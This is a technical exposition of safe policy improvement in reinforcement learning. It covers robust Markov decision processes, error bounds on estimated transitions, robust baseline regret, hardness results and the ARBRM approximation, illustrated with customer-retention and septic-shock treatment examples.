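# Robust planning under model uncertainty when data mostly comes from a baseline policy

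## Background: an estimated model, its errors and a policy already in use

Robust planning is the search for a decision rule that performs acceptably under every plausible model of a system, not only the one that best fits the data. Planners need it whenever they know the system only through a finite set of records. In a common version of the problem, an organisation already uses a rule (the baseline), nearly all the records come from that rule, and the planner wants a replacement that is sure to do at least as well. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good actions from rewards, call this safe policy improvement. The records contain a lot of information about the choices the baseline makes and little about any other choice.

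Suppose an online service classes each customer every week as new, active or drifting away, and sends a discount, a reminder or nothing. The company has followed the same rule for years, apart from occasional trials, and an analyst now proposes a different rule based on a model. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) observe in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* that a manager will usually refuse to deploy an untested rule unless someone can guarantee its performance against the current one. Experience supports this caution. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their book on controlled experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, and that for well-tuned products such as Bing and Google the rate on some measures is about 10–20%. A failed idea need not do harm,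 though, and a website can easily test one by showing the new version to a random half of its users.

Doctors treating septic shock support the patient's blood pressure with norepinephrine and may later add a second drug, vasopressin. A 2025 study, OVISS, used the records of more than 14,000 patients to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin, and projected that the rule would have cut the odds of death by about a fifth. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians, uses the study as its test case. It notes that OVISS did not report a prospective trial of the rule, that fairly small unrecorded differences between patients could have influenced the result, and that randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs give only low-certainty evidence of any effect on mortality. The rule may well be good, but the projection rests on records of what clinicians did, and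 none of those patients was treated under the new rule.

### States, actions and return

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state, the decision maker picks an action and collects a reward, and the system moves at random to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. This Markov assumption is restrictive. For example, OVISS described each patient by 14 current variables, and Murray and colleagues point out that such a model neglects trends and earlier treatment, so it may be unable to distinguish patients who need different care.

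An MDP has a finite set $X$ of states and a finite set $A$ of actions, with sizes $|X|$ and $|A|$. The reward $r(x,a)$ for action $a$ in state $x$ lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The transition probability $P(y\mid x,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $y$, and $p_0$ is the distribution of the first state. Petrik and colleagues assume the rewards are known, so only $P$ is uncertain.

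A policy $\pi$ is a complete decision rule. A deterministic policy assigns one action $\pi(x)$ to each state, while a randomised policy assigns probabilities to the actions. To score a policy one adds up its rewards, with later rewards counting for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead gets the weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the main setting in OVISS, a reward 100 steps ahead still counts for 37% of its face value; at $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for almost nothing. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process stops at each step, an interpretation that Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives as an exercise. The return of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards:

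$$\rho(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(X_t,A_t)\Big].$$

Here $X_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ when the decision maker follows $\pi$ and the system follows $P$. Since no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, every return lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

The occupancy of a policy measures how often it visits each state, with the same discounting:

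$$u_\pi(x)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(X_t=x).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies add up to one. (Grand-Clément leaves the factor out and counts state-action pairs instead of states.) For a deterministic policy, the return is the average reward under its occupancy, $\sum_x u_\pi(x)\,r(x,\pi(x))$, divided by $1-\gamma$. Occupancy matters here because a modelling error in a state has little effect on the return of a policy that hardly ever reaches it. It also matters because changing the action in one state shifts the occupancy of every state downstream, so judging the change requires looking at those states too.

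### The baseline, the behaviour policy and the new policy

The baseline policy $\pi_B$ is the rule in use and the standard that any replacement has to meet. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the records. In the company's case, it followed the baseline on most steps and took some other action in occasional trials. The planner computes the new policy, which nobody has ever run.

Much of the literature treats the baseline and the behaviour policy as the same thing. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, refer to "the baseline policy used to collect the data". Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, write that the behavioural policy is "also called baseline in this setting". *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025)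 also takes the behaviour policy as the one to improve on. This is harmless when the policy in use is itself randomised, because trying different actions is then part of the policy, but it is misleading when the baseline is deterministic, as it is for Petrik and colleagues. In one of their experiments, a uniformly random policy gathered the samples, while the baseline was a sensible policy that ignored one of the two coordinates of the state.

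A deterministic baseline that never explores produces data on only one action in each state it visits. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) includes a benchmark about steering on a river, where the natural hand-made rule is deterministic. Data from that rule alone could not support any comparison between actions, so the paper mixes in uniformly random actions with weight 0.1. A uniform draw sometimes picks the rule's own action, so the exploration rate $\varepsilon$, the fraction of recorded steps with an action other than $\pi_B(x)$, is a little under 0.1.

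Exploration should be counted separately because the total number of recorded steps doesn't show how few of them cover actions the baseline policy wouldn't take. Suppose the company has 10,000 recorded steps, ten customer states that come up equally often, four actions and an exploration rate of 2%. Then 9,800 steps fall on the ten baseline pairs (a state together with the action the baseline takes there), which makes 980 each. The other 200 are spread over the remaining thirty pairs, fewer than seven each on average, and any improvement on the baseline has to come from those thirty.

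The standard of comparison also changes. If the trial actions are on average worse than the baseline's, the behaviour policy has a lower return than the baseline, and a new policy can beat the behaviour policy while still doing worse than the baseline, which is the policy the company wants to improve on.

### Estimating the model and bounding its error

The simplest way to estimate the transition probabilities is to count. Let $N(x,a)$ be the number of times the records show action $a$ in state $x$, and $N(x,a,y)$ the number of those times on which $y$ came next. The estimate is the observed fraction,

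$$\hat P(y\mid x,a)=\frac{N(x,a,y)}{N(x,a)}.$$

The fraction is undefined for an action that nobody tried in $x$, so a planner needs a convention for such actions. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* disables them in the estimated model.

Write $P^\star$ for the true transition probabilities. The usual measure of the gap between truth and estimate at a pair $(x,a)$ is the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum over all next states of the absolute differences between the two probabilities. It is 0 when they agree and 2 when they have no next state in common. An error function $e(x,a)$ is an upper bound on this distance for every pair. It can come from knowledge of the domain or from the counts, and for counts Petrik and colleagues give

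$$e(x,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(x,a)}\,\log\frac{|X|\,|A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}}.$$

The logarithm is natural, and $\delta$ is the failure probability the planner will tolerate, so the bound holds at all state-action pairs at once with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The formula rests on an inequality that Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003. For a single pair with $N$ independent observations, the probability that the $\ell_1$ distance reaches some value $\eta$ is at most $(2^{|X|}-2)\exp(-N\eta^2/2)$. The factor $2^{|X|}$ appears because the $\ell_1$ distance is twice the largest error on any *set* of next states, and there are $2^{|X|}$ such sets. Allowing each pair a failure probability of $\delta/(|X||A|)$ and solving for $\eta$ gives the error function, after dropping the $-2$, which only loosens the bound. Over all $|X||A|$ pairs, these failure probabilities add up to $\delta$. The proof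 treats $N(x,a)$ as fixed in advance, but in a real log the number of visits depends on how earlier transitions turned out, so a strict treatment needs a slightly larger logarithm.

For a baseline pair of the company above, with $|X|=10$, $|A|=4$, $\delta=0.05$ and $N=980$, the quantity inside the logarithm is $10\cdot4\cdot1024/0.05=819{,}200$, whose logarithm is 13.6. So

$$e=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{980}\cdot 13.6}\approx 0.167.$$

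At most about 8% of the probability (half of 0.167) is assigned to the wrong next states. The bound shrinks only with the square root of the count, so halving it takes four times the data. A state-action pair with only six or seven observations in the same records gets a bound of about 2, which rules out almost nothing. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the amount of data such guarantees require for each pair as substantial, as this small example illustrates.

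### The uncertainty set and the robust problem

The estimate and the error function together define the uncertainty set, the collection of all models that the data leave standing:

$$\Xi=\big\{\xi:\ \lVert \xi(\cdot\mid x,a)-\hat P(\cdot\mid x,a)\rVert_1\le e(x,a)\ \text{ for all } x,a\big\}.$$

If the error function holds, the true model $P^\star$ is one of them.

This set is rectangular, meaning that the errors at different state-action pairs vary independently. Any allowed transition probabilities for one pair can be combined with any allowed ones for the others, and the result is still in the set. Grand-Clément gives examples where this fails. If the transition probabilities out of two different states depend on the same unknown number $p$, then fixing $p$ for one state fixes it for the other, and the set is not rectangular. There is also an intermediate case, in which different states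 are independent but the actions within a state share a parameter.

For the company, rectangularity is a distortion. Customers who respond strongly to discounts in one state probably do so in the neighbouring state as well, yet the set contains models where they respond in the first and ignore discounts in the second. The guarantee survives, because the true model is still in the set, but it has to cover combinations that nobody believes in. What the planner gets in exchange is computation. A robust MDP is a decision problem that judges each policy by its return under the worst model in the set,

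$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \rho(\pi,\xi),$$

and one can picture it as a game in which an adversary, usually "nature", picks the model after seeing the policy. With rectangular errors the adversary can do its worst at each pair separately, so the planner can work out the value $v(x)$ of each state from

$$v(x)=\max_{a}\ \min_{\xi(\cdot\mid x,a)}\Big[r(x,a)+\gamma\sum_{y}\xi(y\mid x,a)\,v(y)\Big],$$

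where the minimum runs over the allowed transition probabilities for that one pair. Repeated substitution solves this equation, much as in an ordinary MDP. For general uncertainty sets the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves all cases in reasonable time), and the best policy may even have to remember the past.

A policy $\pi$ is safe if its true return is at least the baseline's, $\rho(\pi,P^\star)\ge\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)$. Many authors also let a safe policy fall short of the baseline by a small set amount. Since $P^\star$ is unknown, a planner cannot check safety directly, but it can prove it for every model in $\Xi$, and the proof then carries over to the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$. Solving the robust MDP gives a lower bound on the new policy's return but does not determine the baseline's, so it does not by itself prove safety. Petrik and colleagues therefore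 use robust baseline regret, which compares both policies under the same model.

### Planning as if the model were exact

Nominal planning ignores the errors and computes the best policy for $\hat P$. The resulting policy can be worse than the baseline even when every individual estimate is fair.

Suppose that in each of the company's ten states only the chance that the customer goes on to buy matters. This chance is 0.6 under the baseline's action and 0.4 under each of the three alternatives, so the baseline is already optimal. With 980 observations, the estimate for the baseline's action will be very close to 0.6. If each alternative has six observations, it looks better than the baseline when at least four of those six customers bought, which happens 18% of the time when the true chance is 0.4. With three alternatives per state, at least one looks better in about 45% of states. Nominal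 planning switches to an alternative in those states, and each switch lowers the chance of a sale from 0.6 to 0.4.

Each estimate is unbiased, but selecting among them introduces a bias. If an alternative looks worse than it is by chance, the planner passes it over and the error has no effect, but if it looks better than it is, the planner picks it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this as optimisation exploiting a model's prediction errors, so that the predicted value of the chosen policy can far exceed its true value. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the bias is present at any fixed sample size, even when the method for evaluating each single policy is unbiased.

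Limited exploration makes this problem worse, because the actions with the fewest observations have the noisiest estimates and are therefore the most likely to look best by chance. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) warns of this risk. No exploration at all is safer than a little if the model disables untried actions, because the planner can then only return the baseline policy, which leaves performance unchanged.

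Experiments support this arithmetic. On a small grid problem that loosely models customers of a website, Petrik and colleagues found that nominal planning could do significantly worse than the baseline, especially when samples were few. The samples came from a uniformly random policy, so scarce data was enough to cause this, even without lopsided data. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) proves that in some robust MDPs the nominally best policy does worse than choosing actions at random. That result concerns the worst model in the uncertainty set, though, and the policy will usually do better under the true model.

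There is a guarantee for nominal planning, but a weak one, which Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, proved first and which reappears as Theorem 8 of the 2016 paper: the return of the nominal policy falls short of the best achievable return by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{x,a}e(x,a).$$

The maximum runs over all pairs, so a single action tried twice in a rare state sets the bound for the whole problem. The bound is large even with good data everywhere. At $\gamma=0.9$, and with the error of 0.167 at every pair, it is about $30R_{\max}$, while no two policies can differ in return by more than $20R_{\max}$. The bound would fall below $20R_{\max}$ only after about 2,200 observations of every pair, including the pairs the baseline never chooses. It also compares a policy with the optimal policy rather than with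 the baseline. If the baseline is already close to optimal, as a rule refined over years may be, a policy can be well within the bound and still perform worse than the baseline.

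## Comparing the new policy with the baseline under the same model

The simplest way to make sure that a new policy is safe is to be pessimistic about it and optimistic about the baseline. The standard test accepts a policy $\pi$ only if its worst-case return is at least the baseline's best-case return:

$$\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\rho(\pi,\xi)\ \ge\ \max_{\xi\in\Xi}\rho(\pi_B,\xi).$$

If the true model lies in the uncertainty set, any policy that passes the test is safe, because its true return is at least its worst-case return, and the baseline's true return is at most the baseline's best-case return. Petrik and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses this test. It solves the robust MDP and outputs the resulting policy if that policy's worst-case return exceeds the baseline's best-case return. Otherwise it outputs the baseline.

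The test comes from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), which used no model of the system. The user sets a performance level and a tolerated probability of failure. The algorithm returns a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its return reaches that level, and otherwise returns no solution. It uses a fifth of the recorded runs to pick a single candidate and tests it on the rest, because testing two candidates on the same data can double the chance of wrongly passing one. The model-based version doesn't need this split because its bounds hold for every policy at once if the true model is in $\Xi$. When the baseline's return is uncertain, the cautious choice of performance level is the highest return the baseline could have, which gives the inequality above.

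### How a better policy fails the standard test

The two sides of the test can use different models. A transition may go badly in the model on the left side and well in the model on the right, though both models cannot be true. As a result, even the baseline usually fails when compared with itself.

Petrik and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$. In $x_0$, the planner knows the transitions exactly. The baseline's action earns 0 and the optimal action earns 1, and both lead to $x_1$. In $x_1$, both policies take the same action, which earns either $+10/\gamma$ or $-10/\gamma$ depending on the model. Discounting by one step turns this into $+10$ or $-10$.

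| | Good model | Bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the baseline | +10 | −10 |
| Return of the optimal policy | +11 | −9 |
| Difference | +1 | +1 |

The test compares $-9$ with $+10$, so the optimal policy fails, even though it is better than the baseline by exactly 1 under both models. An improvement in $x_0$ would have to be worth at least 20 to pass. Replacing the 10 with a larger number can raise this threshold arbitrarily high, so a planner who relies on this test can lose an arbitrarily large amount.

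The same thing happens with ordinary data. Suppose that the company's ten customer states come up equally often whatever the company does, and that each purchase earns 1. The estimated chance of a purchase under the baseline's action is 0.6 in every state, with a possible error of 0.083 (half of the $\ell_1$ bound of 0.167). A long trial of one alternative in one state gave an estimate of 0.85, with the same possible error. In that state, the alternative raises the chance of a purchase by at least $0.767-0.683=0.084$. A new policy that switches only there improves the average over the ten states by at least 0.008 under every model. But its worst-case average is 0.542 (nine states at 0.517 and one at 0.767), far below the baseline's best-case average of 0.683, so it fails a test that compares the two. The gap comes from the nine states where both policies take the same action.

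### Robust baseline regret

The remedy is to evaluate both policies under one model, take the difference, and only then look for the worst model. Petrik and colleagues look for the largest number $\zeta$ such that some policy beats the baseline by at least $\zeta$ under every model in the set. This is the same as solving

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \big(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big),$$

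where $\pi$ ranges over all randomised policies. This is the robust baseline regret objective. Regret normally means a loss, so strictly speaking the expression is a negative regret, and it is easier to think of the inner minimum as the guaranteed gain of $\pi$ over the baseline.

Any solution $\pi_S$ is safe, and the proof takes two lines. The baseline has a gain of 0 over itself under every model, so the maximum is at least 0. If the error function holds, $\Xi$ contains the true model $P^\star$, so

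$$\rho(\pi_S,P^\star)-\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)\ \ge\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\big(\rho(\pi_S,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The new criterion accepts every policy that the standard test accepts, because the worst difference between the new policy and the baseline under the same model is at least as large as the new policy's worst case minus the baseline's best case. In the two-state example, these values are $+1$ and $-19$.

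A guaranteed gain of exactly 0 is harder to interpret, because the new policy may still be better than the baseline under some models. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) defines one policy as dominating another if its return is at least as high under every model in the set. A policy with a guaranteed gain of 0 or more therefore dominates the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, the first of two actions reaches the only rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and the second reaches it with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5. Neither action earns anything at $\xi=0$, so all policies have the same worst case, but the second action is better for every other value of $\xi$.

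If the baseline takes the first action, switching to the second and changing nothing both have a guaranteed gain of 0. The robust baseline regret objective therefore scores them equally, even though switching is clearly the better choice. Abate and colleagues propose breaking such ties in favour of a policy that no other policy strictly dominates. Their algorithm does this for policies with the best worst-case return, so it would need some adapting to break ties in the gain over a baseline.

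### When only a randomised policy guarantees a gain

In a robust MDP with rectangular errors, some deterministic policy always achieves the best worst-case return. When the planner instead maximizes the worst-case gain over a baseline policy, the best policy may have to be randomized. Petrik and colleagues show this with an undiscounted problem that lasts at most two steps.

In state $x_1$ the planner chooses between $a_1$ and $a_2$. Action $a_2$ ends the process with a reward of 2. Action $a_1$ ends it with a reward of 1 under model $\xi_2$, but under model $\xi_1$ it leads to a second state, where action $a_{11}$ earns 2 and action $a_{12}$ earns 3. The baseline takes $a_1$ and then $a_{11}$. Taking $a_{12}$ in the second state is clearly better, so the only question is what to do in $x_1$.

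| | Return under $\xi_1$ | Return under $\xi_2$ | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: $a_1$, then $a_{11}$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_1$, then $a_{12}$ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin flip between the last two | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

Each deterministic alternative improves on the baseline under one model and only equals it under the other. A policy that takes $a_1$ with probability $p$ (and $a_{12}$ after it) gains $p$ under $\xi_1$ and $1-p$ under $\xi_2$. The smaller gain is largest at $p=1/2$, so a fair coin flip guarantees a gain of 1/2. Since the best deterministic guarantee is 0, no constant factor bounds the loss from considering only deterministic policies.

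The coin flip works because the worst-case model must be chosen before the coin lands. The gain is an average over flips, which suits a company with thousands of customers better than someone making a single decision. The standard test would reject this policy too, since its worst case is 1.5 and the baseline's best case is 2.

### How far the safe policy can fall short of the best one

Theorem 5 of Petrik and colleagues bounds how far $\pi_S$ falls short of $\pi^\star$, the best policy for the true model. Write $\bar e(\pi)=\sum_x u_\pi(x)\,e(x,\pi(x))$ for the average error along a policy's own path, where $u_\pi$ is its occupancy under the true model. Then

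$$\rho(\pi^\star,P^\star)-\rho(\pi_S,P^\star)\ \le\ \min\Big\{\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\bar e(\pi^\star)+\bar e(\pi_B)\big),\ \ \rho(\pi^\star,P^\star)-\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)\Big\}.$$

The loss is small if the model is accurate at the state-action pairs that the optimal policy and the baseline visit often. It is never larger than the loss from keeping the baseline. Errors at actions that neither policy takes, or in states that neither reaches, don't affect the bound. The bound for nominal planning, by contrast, depends on the largest error at any state-action pair.

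In the proof, $\pi_S$ has the largest guaranteed gain, so its gain is at least the guaranteed gain of $\pi^\star$. That guaranteed gain differs from the true gain of $\pi^\star$ by at most the error in evaluating $\pi^\star$ plus the error in evaluating $\pi_B$. Each policy's evaluation error is proportional to the average error along its path.

The first term is very loose at realistic sample sizes. At $\gamma=0.9$, the factor in front is $180R_{\max}$. The company's baseline has an error of 0.167 at every baseline pair, which alone contributes about $30R_{\max}$. The first term drops below $20R_{\max}$, the largest possible gap between two returns, only if the two average errors sum to less than 0.111. If they are equal, this takes about 8,800 observations of every pair the two policies use. If the errors are the same everywhere, the first term is twice the bound for nominal planning. At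 the company's sample sizes, the theorem therefore adds nothing to the guarantee that the new policy is no worse than the baseline.

The bound also doesn't reflect the advantage of using one model for both policies. The last step of its proof separates the two returns and bounds each on its own, as the standard test does, and Petrik and colleagues prove the identical bound for the algorithm based on that test. They do show that the bound is tight. In their example, the baseline's action earns 1 and the alternative earns $1+2\varepsilon$ under the true model, where $\varepsilon$ is a small amount of reward, while both earn $1+\varepsilon$ under another plausible model. No policy has a positive guaranteed gain, so keeping the baseline is a solution, and the planner forgoes $2\varepsilon$. The two policies in that example have no uncertain pair in common. When the policies do share uncertain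 pairs, as in the $\pm10$ example, the loss can be far below the bound.

### Why the comparison is hard to compute

Finding the worst model for a single policy is easy if the errors are rectangular. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) proves that it takes polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) for a class of uncertainty sets that includes the $\ell_1$ sets used here. At each pair, the worst model shifts as much probability as the error function allows towards the next states with the lowest values. Rectangularity is essential because, as Grand-Clément notes, even the worst case of one policy can be hard to compute for general uncertainty sets.

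When two policies are compared under the same model, nature chooses that model to make the new policy's return as low as possible relative to the baseline's. At a state-action pair that both policies use, making a bad next state more likely lowers both returns. Whether this helps or harms the new policy by comparison depends on how often each policy reaches the pair and what each does afterwards. These depend on nature's choices at other pairs, so nature can no longer choose the transitions for each pair separately.

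*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) shows where the difficulty begins. It considers whether one given policy can beat another by more than a set amount under at least one model in the set. If the first policy is the baseline and the amount is 0, the answer is no exactly when the second policy is safe under every model.

If the two policies share no uncertain state-action pair, rectangular errors allow the transitions for each policy to be chosen independently, and the worst difference in return can be computed in polynomial time. That difference is the new policy's worst-case return minus the baseline's best-case return, so robust baseline regret gives the same result as the standard test. Comparing the policies under the same model helps only when they share uncertain pairs, and the computation can be hard in those cases.

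The comparison is coNP-hard when there are shared uncertain pairs. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a counterexample that a computer can check quickly. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in coNP, so few researchers expect a fast method that solves every case. Engelen and colleagues prove the result by translating a standard logic problem, deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment, into a comparison of two policies. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements (variables or their negations) to be true.

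In the translation, nature's model assigns a separate truth value to each occurrence of each variable, so a variable can be true in one clause and false in another. The first policy goes through the clauses and earns 1 if these values make every clause true. The second picks a variable at random and loses 1 if all its occurrences have the same value. The difference between their returns reaches 2 only if every clause is true and every variable is consistent, which means the formula has a satisfying assignment. Otherwise the difference is at most $2-1/n$ for $n$ variables. The construction depends on evaluating both policies with the same values. If nature could choose separate values for each policy, it would choose values that make every clause true for the first and consistent values for the second, and the difference would be 2 for any formula of this kind.

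Petrik and colleagues stated in 2016 that both checking a given policy and finding the best one are NP-hard. Engelen and colleagues point out that the 2016 proof works only under a restrictive condition on the policies. Their own proof, for comparing two given policies, does not need this condition. The improvement matters because in the last step of the 2016 proof, the new policy takes one action in every state and the baseline takes the other. The two policies therefore have no state-action pair in common, which is the easy case when errors are rectangular.

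### A worst model in the middle of the range

If neither policy can return to a shared uncertain pair after leaving it, it is enough to check the extreme models, where each transition is as bad or as good as the error function permits. The largest difference then occurs at a corner of the uncertainty set, so a counterexample is a model that one can write down exactly, and the comparison is in coNP. If a policy can return to the pair, the worst model may lie in the interior of the set.

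Engelen and colleagues give a small example with $\gamma=1/2$. From the starting state, the process moves to a state $c$ with unknown probability $x \in [0,1]$, and otherwise to a state $g$ worth 2. The two policies differ only in $c$, where the first returns to the start without penalty and the second stops with no reward. State $c$ could represent a customer leaving without buying, and the first policy would bring such customers back to the shop.

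Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the two returns. The first policy satisfies

$$V_1=\tfrac12\Big(x\cdot\tfrac12V_1+(1-x)\cdot2\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_1=\frac{1-x}{1-x/4},$$

and the second has $V_2=1-x$. The first policy is therefore ahead by

$$V_1-V_2=\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}.$$

The difference is 0 at both ends of the range and positive in between. If $x=0$, no customer leaves, and if $x=1$, no customer ever buys, so bringing people back has no effect. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x^2-8x+4=0$, so the difference is largest at $x=4-2\sqrt3\approx0.536$, where it equals $7-4\sqrt3\approx0.072$.

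Suppose the first policy is the baseline. A planner who checks only $x=0$ and $x=1$ will find a tie and conclude that the second policy is safe, although it is worse for every value in between. Engelen and colleagues combine many such loops so that the comparison amounts to deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole number. Rounding can give the wrong answer if the sum is very close to that number. Without rectangularity, the comparison is even harder, equivalent to deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real values of its variables.

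These results concern the hardest instances, and many practical ones may be much easier, but they explain why planners use approximations. The algorithm ARBRM, for example, sets the error on baseline pairs to zero, and methods for large problems optimize the same objective with learned models.

### Regret against the best policy for each model

Many papers on robust planning use "regret" for a different comparison. They measure how far a policy falls short of the best policy for each model, and then minimise the largest shortfall:

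$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \Big(\max_{\pi'}\rho(\pi',\xi)-\rho(\pi,\xi)\Big).$$

Minimax regret compares the new policy with the best policy for each model, whereas robust baseline regret always compares it with $\pi_B$. A policy with low minimax regret is never far from the best achievable result, but it can be worse than the baseline.

In an example from Engelen and colleagues, a machine part slips by an unknown amount $p$ between 0 and 1, and an operator chooses a calibration $c$ from 0, 1/8, 2/8, ..., 1. The chance of success is $1-(p-c)^2$. The minimax regret choice is $c=1/2$, whose chance of success is never more than 1/4 below that of the best calibration. Suppose the machine is currently set to $c=0$. If $p=0$, changing to $c=1/2$ lowers the chance of success from 1 to 3/4. The only safe choice is to keep $c=0$, even though that setting has a regret of 1 if $p=1$.

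Minimax regret makes more sense when there is no policy in use to protect. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, motivate it with the example of a rescue team preparing for several possible layouts of a disaster area. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, also measures regret against the best policy for each model. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) treats the two criteria separately for one-step decisions. In that setting, the solution under the baseline criterion is simply to keep the baseline's decision wherever the plausible range for the effect of changing it includes zero.

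Minimising this kind of regret is also hard. According to *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026), Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that it is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. Lutz and colleagues prove NP-hardness for a finite list of models and a single deterministic policy. The two kinds of regret coincide if the baseline is optimal under every model, and Engelen and colleagues use this to extend their hardness results from one kind to the other. They add an action that only the baseline takes, with a bonus large enough to make the baseline optimal under every model. The regret of any other policy then equals its largest shortfall against the baseline, plus a known constant.

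## Setting the error of baseline actions to zero

Approximate Robust Baseline Regret Minimization (ARBRM) avoids the hard comparison by shrinking the uncertainty set. It treats the estimated transition probabilities as exact for every state-action pair the baseline policy uses and keeps the full error for all other pairs. Petrik and colleagues present it as a simple, practical method and a starting point for better approximations.

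The algorithm takes the estimated model $\hat P$, the baseline policy and the error function. It goes through all state-action pairs and replaces the error function with

$$\tilde e(x,a)=\begin{cases} e(x,a) & \text{if } a\neq\pi_B(x),\\ 0 & \text{if } a=\pi_B(x).\end{cases}$$

It then solves the robust baseline regret problem for the smaller set $\tilde\Xi$ of models that lie within $\tilde e$ of the estimate,

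$$\tilde\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\tilde\Xi}\ \big(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big),$$

and returns the solution.

The replacement gives a baseline pair an error of zero whether the records show it five times or 5,000 times. Petrik and colleagues defend this choice partly by pointing to the amount of data a baseline in use produces. In the company's case, ten errors of 0.167 become zero and the other thirty stay at about 2. An error of 2 allows any next state, so ARBRM values each of those thirty alternatives as if it always led to the worst state. ARBRM will therefore rarely pick an alternative with so few trials.

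The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller case. A decision maker acts once, and the process then ends in success, worth 10, or failure, worth 0. Counting the start, there are three states, and there are two actions. The records show the baseline's action 950 times, with success in half of them, and the alternative 50 times, with success in 40. At $\delta=0.05$ the quantity inside the logarithm is $3\cdot2\cdot2^3/0.05=960$, so the errors are

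$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{950}\log 960}\approx0.120\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{50}\log 960}\approx0.524.$$

ARBRM replaces 0.120 with 0 and keeps 0.524.

### Why the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP

Proposition 7 of Petrik and colleagues says that if the error is zero on every baseline pair, the robust baseline regret problem has the same solutions as a robust MDP. The proof is short. The baseline's return depends only on the transition probabilities of baseline pairs, because the baseline never takes any other action. Every model in $\tilde\Xi$ agrees with $\hat P$ on those pairs, so $\rho(\pi_B,\xi)=\rho(\pi_B,\hat P)$ for all of them. Subtracting a constant changes neither which model is worst for a policy nor which policy is best:

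$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi\in\tilde\Xi}\big(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi\in\tilde\Xi}\rho(\pi,\xi)\;-\;\rho(\pi_B,\hat P).$$

With the full errors, the baseline's expected result in the small case ranges from 4.40 to 5.60 across models, but under ARBRM it is 5.00 in every model. The baseline is one of the candidate policies and achieves $\rho(\pi_B,\hat P)$, so the gain that ARBRM computes is never negative and the planner needs no separate test at the end.

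This agrees with the finding of Engelen and colleagues that two policies are easy to compare when they share no uncertain state-action pairs. Any state-action pair that a new policy shares with the baseline is a baseline pair, and ARBRM removes the error from all baseline pairs. These include pairs that the new policy doesn't use, although comparing two given policies would be easy even if those pairs kept their error.

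Fixing the shared pairs is harmless in the two-state example in which an uncertain action earns $+10$ or $-10$ after discounting. Both policies take that action, and ARBRM fixes its transitions at their estimate, which adds the same amount to both returns whatever the estimate is. The optimal policy's return is higher by 1, so ARBRM selects it.

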